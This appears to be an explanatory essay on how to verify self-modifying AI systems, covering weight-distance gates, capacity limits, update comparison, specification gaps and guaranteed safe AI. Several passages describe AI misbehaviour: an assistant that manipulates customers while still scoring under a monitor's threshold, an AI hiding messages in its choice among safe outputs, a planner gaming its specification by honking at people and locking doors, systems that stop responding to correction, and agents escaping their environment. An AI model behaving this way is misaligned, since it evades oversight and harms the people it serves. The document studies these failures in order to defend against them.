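Scrivens proposes to avoid the ceiling by checking how far a change moves the weights. Suppose that on a set of known routes, the warehouse robot stays at least 0.5 metres from every shelf. Suppose also that moving the weights by a distance x, in suitable units, shifts its path by at most 10x metres. A change smaller than 0.05 can't make the robot hit a shelf on those routes. In general, if the margin is m and the path shifts by at most L times the distance the weights move, the gate accepts any weights within m/L of the original ones. These weights form a *Lipschitz ball*, and L is a *Lipschitz constant*.

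This gate never accepts an unsafe change if m and L are correct. The theorem about overlapping groups doesn't apply, because the gate has found a region that contains only safe versions. For a controller with 240 weights, all 200 versions tested inside the ball were safe.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, by training 147,456 additional weights. A version counted as safe if its *perplexity*, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 versions tested inside the ball passed, but so did 92 of 100 versions outside it, so this was a weak test of the boundary. A model could also become much more willing to help with a crime without much change in perplexity.

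The claim of zero errors on GPT-2 depends on an estimate of L, which Scrivens obtained by measuring how perplexity changed in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five. With so many weights, random probes can easily miss the direction in which the model changes fastest, and training may well move in that direction. Scrivens reports guarantees without such estimates only for up to 17,408 weights.

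A formula also gives a provable limit on how much a change to the weights can affect each layer. The resulting ball in weight space has room for only about 3.5 training steps on GPT-2 and 2.3 on a model with seven billion weights.

After the robot's weights change, the old margin no longer applies. If they move by 0.04, the robot's path may shift by 0.4 metres, leaving only 0.1 metres of the original margin. The next change could then be at most 0.01. To allow a larger one, engineers would have to measure the new path's margin on every route. If they drew another ball of radius 0.05 around the new weights without measuring, small errors could add up until the robot hit a shelf. The quick distance check therefore works only between slower safety checks.

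### Keeping the system able to learn

Some changes raise a system's score while weakening the evidence that the score provides. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) give the example of a learner that uses a polynomial to separate two kinds of points on a line. The learner is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score on its existing data. With 100 points, a polynomial of degree 99 can reproduce any labels, even random ones, so the learner's perfect score on those points is no evidence of how well it will classify new ones.

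The *capacity* of a family of models measures this flexibility. One version, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree up to d on a line, it is d + 1.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its *distribution-free* learning guarantees if and only if the family of all models it could reach has bounded capacity. With such a guarantee, a learner given enough data will probably get close to the best available model, whatever distribution the data come from. Bounding the capacity at each step is not enough. A learner that holds only one rule at a time but can replace it with any other loses the guarantee, because the rules it could reach have unlimited capacity as a family.

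Their proposed gate accepts a change only if it meets two conditions:

- The new version does better on separate validation data by at least a set margin.
- The new family stays within a fixed capacity limit, which depends on how much data is available.

With suitable settings, each accepted change probably also reduces the error on new data. This assumes that the training and validation examples are independent samples from the same unchanging distribution. An agent that repeatedly uses the same validation examples to design its next version would violate this assumption.

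The capacity limit is hard to use for a coding agent. If the agent's harness may contain up to 10 kilobytes of code, the general limit on capacity is about 80,000, and worst-case guarantees for a family of that capacity require at least tens of thousands of examples. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its best agents on 200 examples. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, as it often does in large neural networks despite their enormous capacity, but developers then need other evidence.

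The same researchers also warn that a system may gradually stop responding to correction. To detect this, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* recommends giving each new version a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much it changes in response.

### Comparing updates that earn the same score

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) addresses unsafe changes that look identical to safe ones in the gate's tests. In one simulated task, an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates earned the same task score in the same number of steps, but two disturbed the sushi. A gate that measures only the score and the number of steps cannot distinguish the four updates.

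DoppelVet adds a comparison before the agent adopts an update:

1. It searches for an alternative update that gets exactly the same results from the existing gate but leads to visibly different behaviour.
2. It runs both updates from the same starting state.
3. It asks a language model whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. It asks twice, with the two behaviours in a different order, and averages the answers.
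4. If there is no suitable alternative, or the answers disagree, the agent stays as it is.

The team tested this on 464 starting programs in small grid-based simulations, with ten rounds of self-modification each. With the original gate, safety degraded at some point in 30.39 percent of runs. DoppelVet reduced this to 0.43 percent, or two runs, and neither was still degraded at the end. The rate with the best rival method was 6.68 percent. DoppelVet also kept 89.58 percent of the safe updates it could have accepted, so its low rate didn't come from rejecting nearly everything.

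These simulations were small enough for the researchers to try every possible program. The improvement was much smaller for customer-service agents that saved notes in their memory. They broke rules in 34 of 176 conversations with DoppelVet, compared with 40 under the original gate. Duan and colleagues point out that preferring one update to another doesn't certify either as safe, because both may be harmful or the language model may fail to recognise the harm.

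Another approach looks for cases where a new memory would do harm. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test each proposed memory on tasks where it should help, on similar tasks where it might not apply, and on tasks the agent could already do. If a useful memory does harm only in certain cases, the system narrows the conditions for using it and tests it again.

With this method, 3.6 percent of accepted updates were harmful. That is low for a single update, but the risk adds up over many updates. The statistical bounds that Tang and colleagues prove also apply only to the kinds of task they drew their tests from.

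### Situations the tests did not sample

Suppose the warehouse robot encounters a wet floor on one trip in 10,000, and its new planner brakes too late each time. A test of 1,000 random trips would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. If none of those trips ended in a collision, the engineers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the collision rate was below about 0.3 percent. A robot that makes 200 trips a day would encounter a wet floor about every seven weeks.

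More random trips would eventually reveal this fault. But if all the tests took place in the main hall, no number of them would reveal a danger in the loading bay. Like the braking proof, the certificate would no longer apply if a new planner sent the robot there.

The same problem can arise when an agent changes its harness. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) note that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so a harness that changes between assessments can go untested. If an agent gives itself a messaging tool after an assessment, the earlier tests can't show how the agent will use it.

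## What do the proofs leave out?

A proof can cover the rare wet floor that a thousand test trips would probably miss, but only if its world model includes wet floors. It also guarantees only what is in its specification, which may not be what people want. As Kang and Kim note, even a proof that nobody can exploit a program moves the risk elsewhere rather than removing it completely.

### Why "does not manipulate" is hard to specify

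To state a requirement formally, an engineer needs a model that contains everything the requirement mentions, and a rule that determines whether a given run breaks it. Some requirements supply both easily:

| Requirement | What the model must contain | When a run breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not crash | The processor's registers and memory | It stops with an error or uses memory it may not use |
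| The robot keeps its distance | The positions and speeds of the robot and the shelf | The robot is moving when the distance reaches the limit |
| The assistant does not manipulate its user | What the user believes and wants, and how each reply changes it | No agreed rule |

An AI can manipulate people without saying anything false, so defining manipulation as false statements would miss some cases. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. A shopping assistant could likewise steer a customer by quoting only the good reviews of a product, even if all of them are real.

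A better definition might require that the customer buy only what she would have bought with all the relevant information. Logic can express this kind of comparison, since relational proofs already compare two runs of a program. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This could work for a power grid, because engineers can calculate the load on each line with and without a proposed change, but they would need a model of the customer's mind to work out what she would have bought.

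Even with such a model, people would have to agree on what counts as manipulation. A doctor who shows a smoker photographs of diseased lungs is telling the truth, but also means to frighten him.

Engineers could avoid defining manipulation by training a neural network to recognise it and requiring every reply to score below 0.5. A program can check the score, and a wrapper like SEVerA's could enforce the limit whatever the assistant's weights are. But the proof would cover only the scores. An assistant rewarded for sales during training might learn replies that manipulate customers and still score 0.4.

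### How a successor can outgrow its specification

Suppose the engineers want the warehouse robot to give way to people. They write the specification as "the robot's speed is zero whenever a person is within 2 metres", and they prove that the first planner satisfies it. That planner stops and waits until people have walked past.

The robot scores higher for faster deliveries, and one of its new planners learns to sound the horn at people from 5 metres away. They jump aside, so the robot rarely has to stop. This planner satisfies the specification on every run, and the gate accepts it. The distance rule matched what the engineers wanted only while the robot kept its distance by stopping.

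A later successor gains a wireless connection to the building's doors. It locks the door to an aisle before driving in, so nobody can come within 2 metres. The proof is still valid, but people might now be trapped in a fire. The original specification didn't mention doors because the original robot couldn't operate them, so it is inadequate for a robot that can.

A frame condition, which limits what else a program may change, would help here. If the robot may change only its own position and the boxes it carries, it can't lock doors, even if the engineers never thought of doors. But it also can't call a lift until somebody decides which uses of the lift are safe.

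Taken literally, this condition also forbids the robot from using its horn to make people move. But a verifier could detect that violation only if the world model described how people react to the noise.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed plan for supplying such models is *guaranteed safe AI*, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In this plan, a powerful AI system doesn't act on the world directly. It proposes an output, such as a schedule for a power grid, and the output then goes through three components:

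- The world model predicts what the output could lead to, including how likely each outcome is.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the output against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

The train that must stop in time is a small example. Its equations of motion are the world model, d ≥ 0 is the specification, and KeYmaera X is the verifier.

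Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much assurance it would give. For world models, the lowest grade is no explicit model. Higher grades include neural-network simulators that nobody can interpret, causal models that experts have audited, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws. Specifications range from none to a complete description of what people might want in any situation.

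The scale for verifiers starts with no quantitative guarantee. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, a verifier at levels 6 and 7 estimates a probability, and the estimate would approach a correct limit if the verifier could run long enough, but nobody can rely on it at any given moment. At levels 8 and 9, the verifier proves a limit, for example that a component has at most a 1 percent chance of ever exceeding 15 degrees.

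The world model and the specification describe the AI's surroundings, not its internal workings, so engineers can reuse both when a successor replaces the AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest case for such guarantees in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). They argue that a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has flaws and that a sufficiently powerful AI will find and exploit them, so only a proof that there are no flaws would be enough. They propose computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in approved places or stop working after a set time.

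The first part of this argument has held up well. Proofs exposed hundreds of bugs in libraries that developers had already tested heavily. OpenAI had also tested and validated the environment that its agents broke out of in July 2026. A proof that they could not escape would have needed an accurate model of the whole environment. The argument explains why people need such proofs, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce them.

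### The case against it

Dickson doubts that anyone can produce such proofs soon for the threats that matter most. His main objection is that a proof applies to symbols, and engineers can only approximate the physical world with symbols. When NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, its engineers had verified that bugs in the on-board software would not make the landing fail, but they had not proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

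Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell with two billion atoms. Dickson argues that to predict precisely whether a new virus is harmful, scientists would have to simulate years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion much larger cells.

They would also need to know what state that body was in at the start. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

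Dickson's last objection concerns hardware. A laboratory that buys a DNA synthesiser with a valid proof of safety still has to establish that the machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden defects. He expects this to require continuous physical inspections. Someone using a chatbot on a company's servers can't inspect the hardware at all.

### Models that are cautious instead of exact

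The main reply is that a world model can be incomplete and still be sound. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction can be true without being exact, and it may be all the proof needs. Such a model doesn't require complete data about the starting state either, because it can cover a range of starting states.

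The same approach could reduce the virus problem from simulating a body to checking every pairing of a protein in the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, scientists would model a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres and work out whether the two proteins could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

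This is a much easier calculation, but it covers only one way of doing harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The protein models would also have to err on the safe side every time, which a model that usually works may not do. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, for example, trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber on its bat with three extra springs. That was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the error.

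A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he exaggerates the proposals, which address narrower questions than whether any piece of DNA could ever cause harm. For example, a synthesiser could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove that it never makes anything on the list. However, it could still make a pathogen that an AI system had just designed, because the new pathogen would not be on the list yet.

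Cautious models work badly for individual people. A sound model of one reader would have to allow for almost any reaction to almost any sentence, so the verifier would reject every chatbot reply. Large groups are easier to model, because a million households use electricity more predictably than one does. The defence therefore recommends the method for subjects that scientists understand well and aren't chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains, and accepts that it is unpromising for chatbots. Engineers could still cover a wide range of uses by building many narrow systems.

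### Guarantees with a probability

Dickson also complains that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. The defence's reply is that a proved upper limit on the probability of failure is also a real guarantee, although it doesn't provide certainty.

Such a limit is less useful the more often the system acts. If a synthesiser has at most a one-in-a-million chance per order of making something dangerous, and it handles 10,000 orders a day, the guarantee allows an average of one dangerous product every 100 days. A proof of the limit also depends on the probabilities in the world model, which may be wrong.

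Engineers can make the proof easier by shortening the period it covers. They might verify an AI system for one day at a time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless they can verify it again. This suits a self-modifying system because engineers can check at each renewal whether the assumptions still hold for the newest version. A model monitor like the train's can also reveal a false assumption, though perhaps too late to recover.

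### What the system chooses within the rules

When several outputs satisfy the specification, the proof doesn't determine which one the AI will choose. If 1,024 grid schedules are all safe, the AI can encode 10 bits of information in its choice, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Over many schedules, the AI could use these choices to encode a hidden message.

One remedy is to prove that the acceptable answer is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If that proof is too difficult, engineers could limit how much information the choice can carry. Either remedy removes some of the freedom that makes a control envelope useful, since a learning controller needs several safe actions to choose from.

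### Matching the proof to the machine

For the hardware problem, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware to protect that system. A signature can show that the installed software is the version the verifier checked, but not that the chip works as designed, so the trusted base still includes the chip and the factory that made it.

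Self-modification makes this harder because every change invalidates the old signature. The gate has to sign each version it accepts, and the machine has to refuse to run anything unsigned.

### A ceiling on capability

The defence presents guaranteed safe AI as a way to contain and use systems that may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, but that can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone. This limit matters especially for self-modification. A world model that is sound for known physics may not be sound for an effect that only the AI knows about.

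A self-improving system could start below that ceiling and later rise above it, even if every change met the specification. The proof would look the same before and after. Developers would therefore need a separate way to measure each version's capability, with a margin for error, and would have to stop the changes before the world model became unreliable.

### Has AI removed the bottleneck?

Dickson expected that AI would help with proofs but not with the harder work of modelling and specification. He thought major help with serious threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all, which would be too late. A commenter on his essay cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a human PhD level by 2026, and the commenter predicted that this would open "the floodgates" for safety applications.

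The forecast about theorem proving was correct, or even too cautious, since Claude has produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dickson's point about modelling has held up better, because Claude's proofs for 123 libraries relied on an existing mathematical description of a processor, and no comparable description of a human being exists.

AI could help people write models too, for example by suggesting missing parts or finding cases where a draft specification allows something absurd. The defence advises against automating this work completely, because errors in the model, or sabotage by the AI, would then affect every proof based on it.

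### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested these ideas since mid-2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. At first, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

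The plan included paying a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could do this work, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that strand as cancelled. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He had come to think the programme would probably not select any team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this strand into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

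In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

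The Keystone project is building verified software for running large language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that many customers' requests may share one processor, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or shut down a service that businesses and governments depend on. According to the project's funding call, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker can confirm the proofs. If Keystone succeeds, customers will be able to rely on the software to keep their requests separate, but they will have no more reason than before to trust what the language model writes.

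The change of direction makes the programme more achievable and less ambitious. Software has exact models, so most of Dickson's objections don't apply to it. But securing the computers around an AI system is a smaller goal than guaranteeing what the system does in the world.

Other researchers are considering the same smaller goal. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes the question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that securing only the parts people can define formally would still leave AI agents far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

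Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the work will be getting the specifications and assumptions right. Her programme therefore funds research on how people with different interests can agree on acceptable risks, and on tools that reveal hidden assumptions and unexpected consequences. In the warehouse, such a tool might show the engineers a run in which nobody comes within 2 metres of the robot because it keeps sounding its horn. The engineers would then have to decide whether to allow that, and change the specification if they decided against it.
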